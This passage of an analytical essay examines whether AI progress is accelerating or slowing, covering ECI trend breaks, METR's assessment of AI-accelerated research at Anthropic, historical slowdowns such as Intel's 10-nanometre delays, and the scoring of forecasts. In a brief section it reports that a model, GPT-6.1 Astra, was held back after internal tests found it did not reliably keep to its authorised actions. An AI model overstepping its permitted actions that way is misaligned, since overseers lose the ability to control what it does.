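The three periods overlap, so they are not independent measurements. If growth sped up once, early in 2024, the 131-day figure combines a slow year with two fast ones, and any starting date after the change should give a doubling time of about 89 days. If growth has been speeding up continuously, each later starting date should give a shorter doubling time. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires starting in 2025 or later, but halving the length of the record makes the estimated slope about 2.8 times as uncertain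 at a constant rate of releases.

The estimated growth rate also depends on where the frontier stood at the start of the period. Starting in 2024 leaves out most of GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI but includes any catching up that followed, which makes growth look faster. METR's November doubling time of about 110 days is not evidence that growth has slowed from the 89-day doubling time, because METR changed the tasks between the two estimates.

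### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, from internal as well as public benchmarks. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the new model stood well above the line through its earlier ones. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates for two possible break dates:

| Break placed at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
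|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The later slope more than doubled when the break moved by less than three months. The steeper slope depends almost entirely on the difference in score between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out two months apart. Forecasting AI Futures reads their scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161, a gain that used to take roughly six months.

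At the old rate, the gain would have been less than 3 points, so Mythos Preview scored a little over 5 points above the old trend. If scores scatter by 1.5 points, as in the example above, this gap is about 2.5 standard errors. That passes the threshold for a date fixed in advance but not the stricter one for a date chosen because a model stood out. A single model also cannot show whether the slope changed or only the level. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, which is consistent with a one-off jump, although it belonged to a different line of models.

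Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the existing trend on the public ECI. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depended more on mathematics at the top of the scale. A reader replied that the two charts used the same Anthropic scores, and that Ramez Naam, who made the public version, had only converted them so they could appear alongside those of OpenAI and Google models.

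If the reader is right, the two findings hardly conflict, because the jump with Mythos Preview brought Anthropic, which had been behind, back to an industry frontier that was rising at its usual rate.

Todd also reports that Anthropic had anchored its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. This error could make Mythos Preview look better relative to other companies' models, but it cannot explain the bend in Anthropic's own line, because shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change the ratio between the two slopes.

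An unusually large increase in training compute is a more plausible cause. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is close to the industry trend but may have been a bigger step than usual for Anthropic. Such a step brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't repeat it every two months. Todd thought the most likely explanation was either a step like this or chance.

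### Could AI assistance explain it?

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. It conceded that it could not give public evidence for this because the details were sensitive.

Its technical staff estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Converting this into faster progress requires an assumption about how much progress depends on researchers and how much on compute. Suppose progress rises as productivity to the power ε. Anthropic said that doubling the overall rate would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it saw, or about 40x, which implies

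ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19.

A fourfold gain would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt calculated that a true fourfold gain would make it 1.75 times as fast, which corresponds to an ε of 0.40. But he thought the real productivity gain was about 1.6-fold, which Todd estimates would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Researchers had also built Mythos Preview with help from earlier models, which they rated as less useful.

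### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Models from the following six months settled part of the dispute. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and research methods, and interviewed about 15 people. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

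METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own judgment was also "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This wider range is appropriate because the confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong things.

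The new slope, about 29 points a year, is almost the same as the 28.8 that Anthropic estimated in April with the break at Opus 4.5. That estimate held for another six months, while the estimate of 67.4 points a year did not. The 29 and 28.8 figures share some data, so their agreement is not a fully independent test, but it is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was not just a fluke.

Part of the result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported a speed-up of 1.7x without the newest internal models. Zvi notes that, with the public models alone, one could still describe Mythos Preview as a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend. If METR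 dated the internal models by the end of training and most older models by their later release, that difference alone would make the recent trend line somewhat steeper.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. On one version, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Two of the internal models also shared dates with public models and scored within 2 points of them, so they are probably versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it appears to.

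According to the Argentine news site Infobae, METR gave further reasons why it might have overestimated the speed-up, including the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check and the possibility that growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The second reason is more plausible because Anthropic's scores on the public ECI nearly plateaued in 2025, just before the break.

### What METR ruled out, and what Anthropic redacted

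METR, which had access to Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing, but it had also been growing before October 2025. Progress speeds up only if some input grows faster than before or becomes more effective.

It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about this estimate, and thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, growth without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Staff told METR that the models mostly worked as assistants. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

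Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and did so extensively. METR says the public version of its roughly 100-page report lacks most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's data requests. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers speed up.

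The 1.9x figure rests on scores in a published chart, so outsiders can examine it much better than the 80% figure. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that expectations biased the team toward finding one.

Anthropic's safety rules describe a doubling of the rate of progress as a "dramatic acceleration". The confidence interval for the speed-up includes 2, so the benchmark trend alone cannot show whether Anthropic has reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

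### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes that Anthropic's break in trend was the same one OpenAI went through earlier. The rate of progress at the industry frontier about doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's rate rose. Anthropic's rate showed no increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning explains OpenAI's break, it could also explain Anthropic's, without any contribution from coding agents.

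Unlike the AI-assistance explanation, this one accounts for each company speeding up once, by about the same factor. It fits the timing less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and the large scaling-up would have to have come well after that. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, though readers cannot see why.

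Future data could help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic's break came from a delayed switch to a new training method, the company's slope should stay near 29 points a year or fall as the method becomes more expensive to scale. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should keep rising as the assistants improve, and OpenAI, whose researchers also rely on agents, should show a second speed-up.

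Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI assistance matters but thinks METR gave it too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if AI makes them more productive, the company has a reason to buy more of it. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · (R&D compute)^0.45.

If R&D compute stays fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much effective labour. If compute grows along with labour, doubling both is enough, and Tadepalli calculates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute can grow faster while training compute stays on its earlier trend.

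The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, removing either the AI or the compute would have removed much of the gain. The percentages are more useful for predicting the effects of a restriction. On Tadepalli's account, limiting R&D compute would slow Anthropic down considerably even if its AI researchers kept improving.

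### How often trends jump

Past technological trends give a rough base rate for sudden jumps. In a 2020 study of 38 trends, the research group AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. It found ten events that each produced a clear jump of more than a century. For example, the first nuclear weapons produced one in explosive power per kilogram, and early transatlantic telegraph cables produced one in the speed of messages across the ocean.

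About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this size, but on average each trend had only about one per thousand years. These rates are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers looked for trends that people suspected had jumps.

Mythos Preview was a much smaller jump that put Anthropic about four months ahead of its old trend, while AI Impacts generally ignored jumps of less than ten years. Ten years at Anthropic's old rate would be about 155 points on its index. The study therefore suggests that a leap of decades in AI capability is unlikely in any given year, but it provides little evidence about how often a trend's slope doubles or halves.

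### Testing claims of a slowdown

Claims that progress has slowed need the same tests, because scatter produces runs of disappointing models as easily as runs of impressive ones. In early 2024, people were saying that training on ever more text had reached its limits, but Todd points out that Epoch AI dates the faster ECI trend to about that time.

Some methods are better at finding acceleration than slowdown. Of Epoch AI's eight curves, only the bent line and the separate lines for reasoning models can show growth slowing. The others stay straight or steepen. That was reasonable for a study of acceleration, but an analyst looking for a slowdown would have to add curves that flatten and check that they predict new data as well as they fit old data.

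A dataset that contains only record-setting models can hide a slowdown, because it gains no new entries while the frontier is stalled. Epoch AI avoids this in one version of its data by recording the best score so far for each day. If the trend is 15 points a year, four months without a record leave the best score 5 points below the trend line, more than three times the scatter in the earlier example. If the last record was a lucky result 2 points above the line, the shortfall is only 3 points.

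When data are scarce, analysts will tend to detect a doubling in the rate of progress well before they could detect a halving. Doubling a slope of 15 points a year changes it by 15 points, while halving it changes it by only 7.5. In the example with three releases over four months, a doubling would reach 2.4 standard errors and a halving 1.2. A complete stop also changes the slope by 15 points, so it is as easy to detect as a doubling.

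In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal task horizon grew slowly from June to October, but he compares that growth with extrapolations of METR's chart and a published scenario, not with growth in the same internal series before June. Showing that progress on practical work has slowed would take a longer record of the same work at the same success threshold.

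Stating the test in advance is the best protection against finding a break only by searching for one. For the ECI example, a forecaster could fit a line to the next eight frontier releases, spread over a year. With a threshold of 2 standard errors, a slope below about 12 points a year would count as a slowdown and one above about 18 as an acceleration. For any slope in between, the forecaster would keep the old trend.

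## Whether one stalled developer or one plateau signals a general slowdown

One developer's setback is weak evidence of a general slowdown, because the frontier depends on whichever developer is doing best. Yet commentators often conclude that AI progress is slowing when a leading developer's new model arrives late or disappoints its users, as they did in November 2024, May 2025 and August 2025. Technology journalists had earlier concluded that Moore's law was slowing when Intel ran into trouble. A plateau in the frontier itself is stronger evidence, but the longest one in the recent AI record ended abruptly.

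### The frontier as a maximum

Let Cᵢ(t) be the best score that developer i has reached by date t. With n developers, the frontier is

F(t) = max(C₁(t), C₂(t), …, Cₙ(t)).

A developer behind the leader can stall without affecting F. If the leader stalls, F stays flat only until a rival overtakes it. For example, if the leader is 3 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its closest rival gains 15 points a year, the rival catches up in about ten weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

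If four of five developers stalled and the fifth kept its pace, the frontier F would rise as before, but further progress would depend on a single company.

A general slowdown requires a lasting cause that developers share. A shortage of training data or chips affects all of them, as does a training method that stops producing gains. Other causes of a stall affect only one developer. For example, experienced staff may leave, a design may fail at large scale, or executives may hold back a finished model because it did badly in safety tests.

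### How much a stall should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a general slowdown has begun. Each of five developers has a 20% chance of stalling over the next year if there is no slowdown and a 40% chance if there is, independently of the others. All of these numbers are assumptions.

The forecaster picks one developer in advance, and it stalls. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a slowdown becomes

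(0.15 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 26%.

Someone who reads that a developer has stalled learns less, because journalists would have reported on whichever company it was. The news is evidence only that at least one of the five stalled, which has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of happening without a slowdown and a 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, chance with one. The probability of a slowdown therefore rises only to 19%.

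Checking on the other four developers makes a large difference:

| Developers stalled, out of five | Probability of a general slowdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 5 | 85% |

If exactly one developer has stalled and the other four are progressing, the forecaster should think a slowdown less likely than before.

The results depend on how severe a slowdown the forecaster has in mind. In a mild slowdown, developers still release better models, so a 40% chance that any given developer stalls may be reasonable. If a true plateau gave each developer an 80% chance of stalling, one stall by a developer named in advance would raise the probability of a plateau to 41%.

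The 85% in the last row depends heavily on the assumption that developers stall independently. Without a slowdown, five independent stalls have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and many temporary problems are more likely than that. A late generation of Nvidia chips, for example, could hold up most developers for some months. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that temporarily stalls all five, whether or not a slowdown has begun. The probability of five stalls is then about 1.0% without a slowdown and 2.0% with one, and the 85% falls to 26%. Even a 0.1% chance of such an event lowers it to 60%. Five simultaneous stalls almost certainly have a common cause, but the forecaster still has to find out whether it will last.

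### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel began producing chips with its 14-nanometre process in late 2014. It had introduced a new process every two years for almost two decades, according to SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. The next process, called 10-nanometre, was therefore due around late 2016. Computing's *'Yield issues' delays Intel's shift to 10nm* gives that as the original date, though Fortune (2018) gives 2015. Intel postponed the process repeatedly.

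| Date | Intel's expected date for 10-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Late 2016 |
| July 2015 | Second half of 2017 |
| Early 2018 | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 2019 |
| August 2018 | Late 2019 for PCs, 2020 for servers |

Many observers treated Intel's delays as evidence about Moore's law. Digital Trends asked whether Intel's struggle pointed to the law's possible end. In 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* noted that coverage was split, because IBM had presented an experimental 7-nanometre chip the week before Intel announced its delay. In 2018, Electronic Design's *Intel Resets Clock on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Process* described Moore's law as "sputtering". Fortune was more careful, writing that progress had stalled "at least for Intel".

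Meanwhile TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design, was starting volume production of its 7-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* cautioned that Intel's and TSMC's process names are not directly comparable. TOP500, a site about supercomputers, considered the 7-nanometre processes of Intel's rivals about as dense in transistors as Intel's 10-nanometre process. Apple was selling phones with TSMC's 7-nanometre chips by September 2018. TSMC's 5-nanometre chips followed in 2020 and its 3-nanometre chips in 2023.

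Intel's trouble came largely from its own plan. To print features smaller than its light could resolve in one exposure, it used several exposures per layer, a technique called multipatterning. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) links this technique to the low yields, meaning too few of the chips worked. TSMC faced the same obstacle, because its first 7-nanometre process also did without extreme ultraviolet light. But Intel had tried to increase density 2.7-fold in a single step. Its chief executive Bob Swan later said this had proved "very complicated", according to PC Gamer's *Intel says it was too aggressive pursuing 10nm*, and promised a twofold increase for the next process, due in 2021. That process was also delayed, and the first processors made with it went on sale in late 2023.

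The pessimists were partly right about the industry, since growth in transistor density did slow, but it slowed much less than Intel's record suggested. Intel took almost five years to increase density 2.7-fold, or 1.4 doublings, so its density doubled about every 3.4 years. TSMC reached a similar density in spring 2018, about three and a half years after Intel's 14-nanometre process, so density at the frontier doubled about every two and a half years, compared with the traditional two.

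A second manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, gave up on its 7-nanometre process in August 2018, leaving three companies at the leading edge. With the probabilities assumed above, two stalls among four manufacturers would raise the chance of a general slowdown from 15% to 28%. GlobalFoundries turned to markets that do not need the newest processes, which suggests the decision was commercial. The rising cost of each new process affects every manufacturer, but TSMC had enough customers to pay for it.

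### The pretraining reports of November 2024

Within about a week in November 2024, three news organisations reported that larger AI models were producing smaller gains. *The Information* wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining (training on huge amounts of text) had levelled off. Bloomberg (republished by NDTV) reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus outperformed its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

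In *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, Sparks (2024) concluded that exponential AI growth might be ending. The evidence was stronger than in most such cases. In the example above, three stalls among five developers raise the probability of a slowdown to 44%. Bloomberg also reported a shared cause, which was that new, high-quality text written by people was getting harder to find.

The reports were at least partly right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 18 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its ECI score of 137.6 was 5 points below that of o1, which had come out two months earlier. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. (The ECI scores in this section come from Epoch AI's edition of June 2026 and differ by up to a few points from earlier editions.)

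High expectations may explain some of the disappointment. GPT-4.5 scored 8 points more than the latest version of GPT-4o, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. This comparison favours GPT-4.5, because OpenAI kept improving the model after the reports and the GPT-3.5 Turbo score belongs to a late version. OpenAI also had a problem of its own, according to *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). It tested the model on internal code that it believed was absent from the training data, but discovered partway through that some of this code had been copied from public sources. The model had therefore memorised what it seemed to have worked out.

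Frontier progress continued because developers had another method, reasoning. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 two months before the reports. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* said at the time that the reports seemed accurate but were easy to misread, and it described reasoning as a way forward. It quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The poker result was weak evidence about language models, but o1 scored 142.7 that December, 6 points above any model available when the reports appeared.

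A shared limit on one method therefore slows the whole field only if no other method can take over. The reports correctly identified a problem that several developers shared, but readers who expected overall progress to slow were wrong.

### Meta's Behemoth

Meta planned to release Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April 2025, then postponed it to June. On 15 May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed it again, to autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough.

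SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) called the delay a possible sign that AI development was slowing, and quoted the researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv as saying, "The progress is quite small across all the labs, all the models". PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted* suggested that scaling laws might be reaching their limits. In *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, Nusca (2025) wrote that Meta was hardly alone, but that its executives blamed the team behind Llama 4. Eleven of the 14 researchers who created the original Llama had left.

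Patel and colleagues, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, later listed what they believed had gone wrong:

- To save memory, Meta divided long texts into fixed blocks. Most layers of the model could not look back past the start of a block, which hurt long chains of reasoning.
- Partway through training, Meta changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts, and performance suffered.
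- It also switched from public web data to data from its own crawler, which the team struggled to clean.
- Nobody with enough authority chose between competing research directions, and some design choices went into the model without proper tests.

Meta has not confirmed this account. If it is right, most of the causes were specific to Meta, such as its choice to change the data source in the middle of a training run, though the shortage of high-quality data affected every developer.

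Meta was also behind its rivals, so it was unlikely to have reached a general limit. Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model that Meta did release in April, scored 133.0 on the ECI, 12 points below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, 3 points below the frontier. The size of Meta's recovery depends on the measure. SemiAnalysis reports that Muse Spark trailed the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks. Epoch AI ranks it above both, though the confidence intervals overlap.

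### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects some of the headlines that followed. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". The longtime critic Gary Marcus attributed the strong reaction partly to very high expectations.

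Many users also did not get GPT-5 at its best. OpenAI used a router to send each request to a version of the model. Willison (2025) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick as saying that people therefore sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst. GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index when set to high reasoning effort, but at minimal effort it ranked below GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April.

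How much GPT-5 improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scored 24 points more than the original GPT-4 on the ECI but only 3 more than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Zvi argued in *GPT-5* that o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement. At the trend rate of 15 points a year, the expected gain over o3 was 4.6 points, so GPT-5 fell short by less than 2. An earlier edition of the index had put the gain at nearly 6 points, which would have been above the trend. METR's original estimates of the time horizons of o3 and GPT-5 imply a doubling time of 197 days, close to its long-run trend of 207.

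Which developer appeared to be stalling also depended on the index. Zvi quotes a comparison based on the Artificial Analysis index in which OpenAI was slowing and Anthropic was progressing steadily. On the ECI, Anthropic had nearly stalled.

After each of these three episodes, the ECI frontier kept rising at close to its usual rate:

| News | ECI frontier at the time | ECI frontier later |
|---|---|---|
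| Pretraining reports, November 2024 | 136.6 | 150.5 after a year |
| Behemoth's delay, May 2025 | 147.1 | 161.3 after a year |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 161.3 after ten months |

The three periods in the table overlap, so they don't independently confirm that such reports are wrong. They also all fall within the same stretch of fast progress, when almost any prediction of a slowdown would have failed.

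### A model held back for safety

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

When a developer holds back a model over safety concerns, the delay is not evidence that training methods have stopped working, since the developer has already built the model. But charts that date progress by public releases omit that model, so a long delay at the leading company could make it look as if frontier capabilities had stopped improving. METR's investigation of Anthropic avoided this problem by including unreleased models.

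Holds on model releases could cause a general slowdown if every major developer adopted them, whether by agreement or because a regulator required it. The best publicly available models would then stop improving. If developers also stopped training, capabilities would stall as well. Forecasters would have to predict how long the policy would last, and past growth rates would be of little help.

### The plateau after GPT-4

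The cases so far concern individual models or companies. In 2023 and 2024 the frontier itself was nearly flat. Epoch AI's scores give the following sequence of records:

| Date | New record | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
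| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |

The frontier rose by 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 14 points in the next seven months. An analyst who extended the slow trend from May 2024 would have predicted about 130 for December, more than 12 points too low. Epoch AI later estimated that around April 2024, when the frontier still looked nearly flat, growth had increased from about 8 points a year to about 15.

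The other developers kept improving. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.4 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.9 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Meta gained 9 points in the nine months between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The frontier stayed flat because these companies had started far behind OpenAI, which did not release a much better model during that time. Their progress was only moderate evidence that the frontier would move again, because catching up by known methods is easier than finding new ones.

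Growth in training compute had also paused. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used less than twice as much compute as GPT-4, while Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 17 and 18 times as much as GPT-4. Someone who knew in early 2024 that companies were preparing much larger training runs had a reason to expect the plateau to end, though reasoning models ended it before the larger models arrived.

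Measurement error may also explain part of the plateau. The confidence interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 121 to 133, much wider than for most later models. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.7. Measured from that version, the rise to GPT-4o is 7 points in 11 months, which matches the old trend of 8 points a year. In such a short series, whether a plateau appears can depend on a single uncertain score at the start.

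### Clock speeds, which stayed flat

Processor clock speeds, by contrast, stalled and did not return to their earlier rate of growth. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004. By early 2006, Intel's top clock speed had been flat for about as long as the ECI's near-plateau lasted, and no one could have told from the speed chart alone whether growth would resume.

Other information could have shown that the slowdown in clock speeds extended beyond Intel. No rival was about to restore the old trend. AMD's fastest desktop processors in 2005 ran below 3 GHz, partly by design. Apple had promised computers with 3 GHz IBM processors by the summer of 2004 but had reached only 2.7 GHz a year later. The slowdown also had a known cause common to all three manufacturers, which could not keep lowering the supply voltage. In 2005 Intel, AMD and IBM all introduced processors with two cores,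 which showed that they no longer expected higher clock speeds to provide most of the gains.

Some later chips were faster, including a 4.7 GHz server processor that IBM sold in 2007, so 4 GHz was not an absolute ceiling. But clock speeds never returned to their earlier growth rate.

### Evidence that would carry more weight

Stalls at several developers would be much stronger evidence of a general slowdown than a stall at one, especially if the forecaster had named the developers in advance. But AI companies are not fully independent. Most use Nvidia chips, and they train on much of the same public text, hire each other's researchers, and copy each other's methods. Google designs its own AI chips, so it is a useful comparison if Nvidia's are late, but TSMC manufactures chips for both companies. Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips, so they could stall for reasons that do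 not apply to American ones.

Evidence of a general slowdown should include stalls on several measures that are not yet saturated. A simultaneous slowdown in the ECI, METR's horizons on long tasks and success rates on real work would be hard to dismiss. Forecasters should include unreleased models where possible, so that they don't mistake safety delays or late launches for technical failures.

A proposed shared cause should also predict which developers and tasks will slow down most. If compute is the limit, developers whose compute is still growing quickly should stall later than the rest. If human-written text is running out, progress should slow more in fields that depend on it than in mathematics and coding, which rely more on reinforcement learning. In November 2024, data scarcity was a plausible explanation for disappointing pretraining runs, but progress continued through reasoning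 models. To slow the whole field, a cause would have to limit such alternatives as well.

Developers' spending is also evidence, because developers see the results of their experiments before the public does. If several cancelled large training runs or chip orders after disappointing results, as chipmakers abandoned plans for faster clocks, that would be stronger evidence of a general slowdown than a late release. Continued spending is weaker evidence against one, since companies may keep investing for fear of falling behind a rival.

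## How the forecasts are scored, and how they have done

Comparing people who predicted a slowdown with people who predicted continued growth is fair only if both groups wrote down their forecasts in advance and are scored by the same rules.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a quantity, a date, a probability or interval, and a rule for deciding the outcome. "AI progress will slow soon" can't be scored because it sets no deadline. The rule is the hardest part to write for AI, because organisations keep revising their benchmarks and definitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

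The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 1.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

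The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The term q(1 − q) remains even for an honest forecaster, and it is largest when q is near 50%. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect that score on questions where the true probability is about 9% or 91%.

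When forecasters predict a quantity, they usually give an interval. If their 80% intervals are calibrated, about 80% of those intervals contain the outcome. Very wide intervals will contain almost any outcome, so width matters too.

Skill compares a forecaster with a simple rule:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error) / (baseline's error).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. For AI, the natural baseline is to extend the recent trend, which takes a few minutes.

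### A poll at METR

Nikola, a METR employee, informally asked colleagues how long the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours (12 people answered) and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours (10 people). Commenters compared these forecasts with the record of 2 hours 42 minutes, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

If the horizon passed 16 hours, the 68% forecast scores 0.32², or 0.10. If it also passed 32 hours, the 29% forecast scores 0.71², or 0.50. The average would then be 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for both. If the horizon instead ended between the two thresholds, the average would be a much better 0.09.

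To measure skill, the table below extends two trends from the release of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It assumes that the logarithm of the result is normally distributed around each trend, with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Forecast | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Average Brier score if both came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff | 68% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 27% | 5% | 0.71 |
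| Doubling every 4 months | 78% | 41% | 0.20 |

The staff's skill is about 0.6 against the older, slower trend and about −0.5 against the faster one. One commenter objected that the staff's forecast was far above the trend, but that is true only of the slower trend. Anyone who claims to have beaten the trend should say which one, and should have chosen it before the outcome was known.

METR's measurements determine whether both events have come true. In May 2026, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", right at the lower threshold. In November, after METR had changed its task suite, Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take about a work week, or roughly 40 hours.

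The old suite could not have settled the 32-hour question because, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none of its tasks took more than 30 hours. The paper also notes that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would lower a 40-hour horizon to 26 hours, which is still above 16 but below 32.

The new suite has tasks long enough to test the forecasts, but its results may not count as the same measurement. Nikola made the forecasts conditional on METR reporting "something analogous" to its earlier metric. A prediction market on the same subject, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, carried a warning that it might be cancelled if new benchmarks made comparison too difficult. METR still reports time horizons, so the 16-hour forecast should probably resolve as true. The 32-hour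 forecast is true on the reported figure, though a strict judge could reasonably void it. Nikola put the chance of avoiding an ambiguous result at around 60%.

A ratio would have been a more reliable threshold. Sixteen hours is about six times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, so the question could have been whether any model would reach six times that horizon on the same suite. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor would then cancel out, provided METR kept testing the older model.

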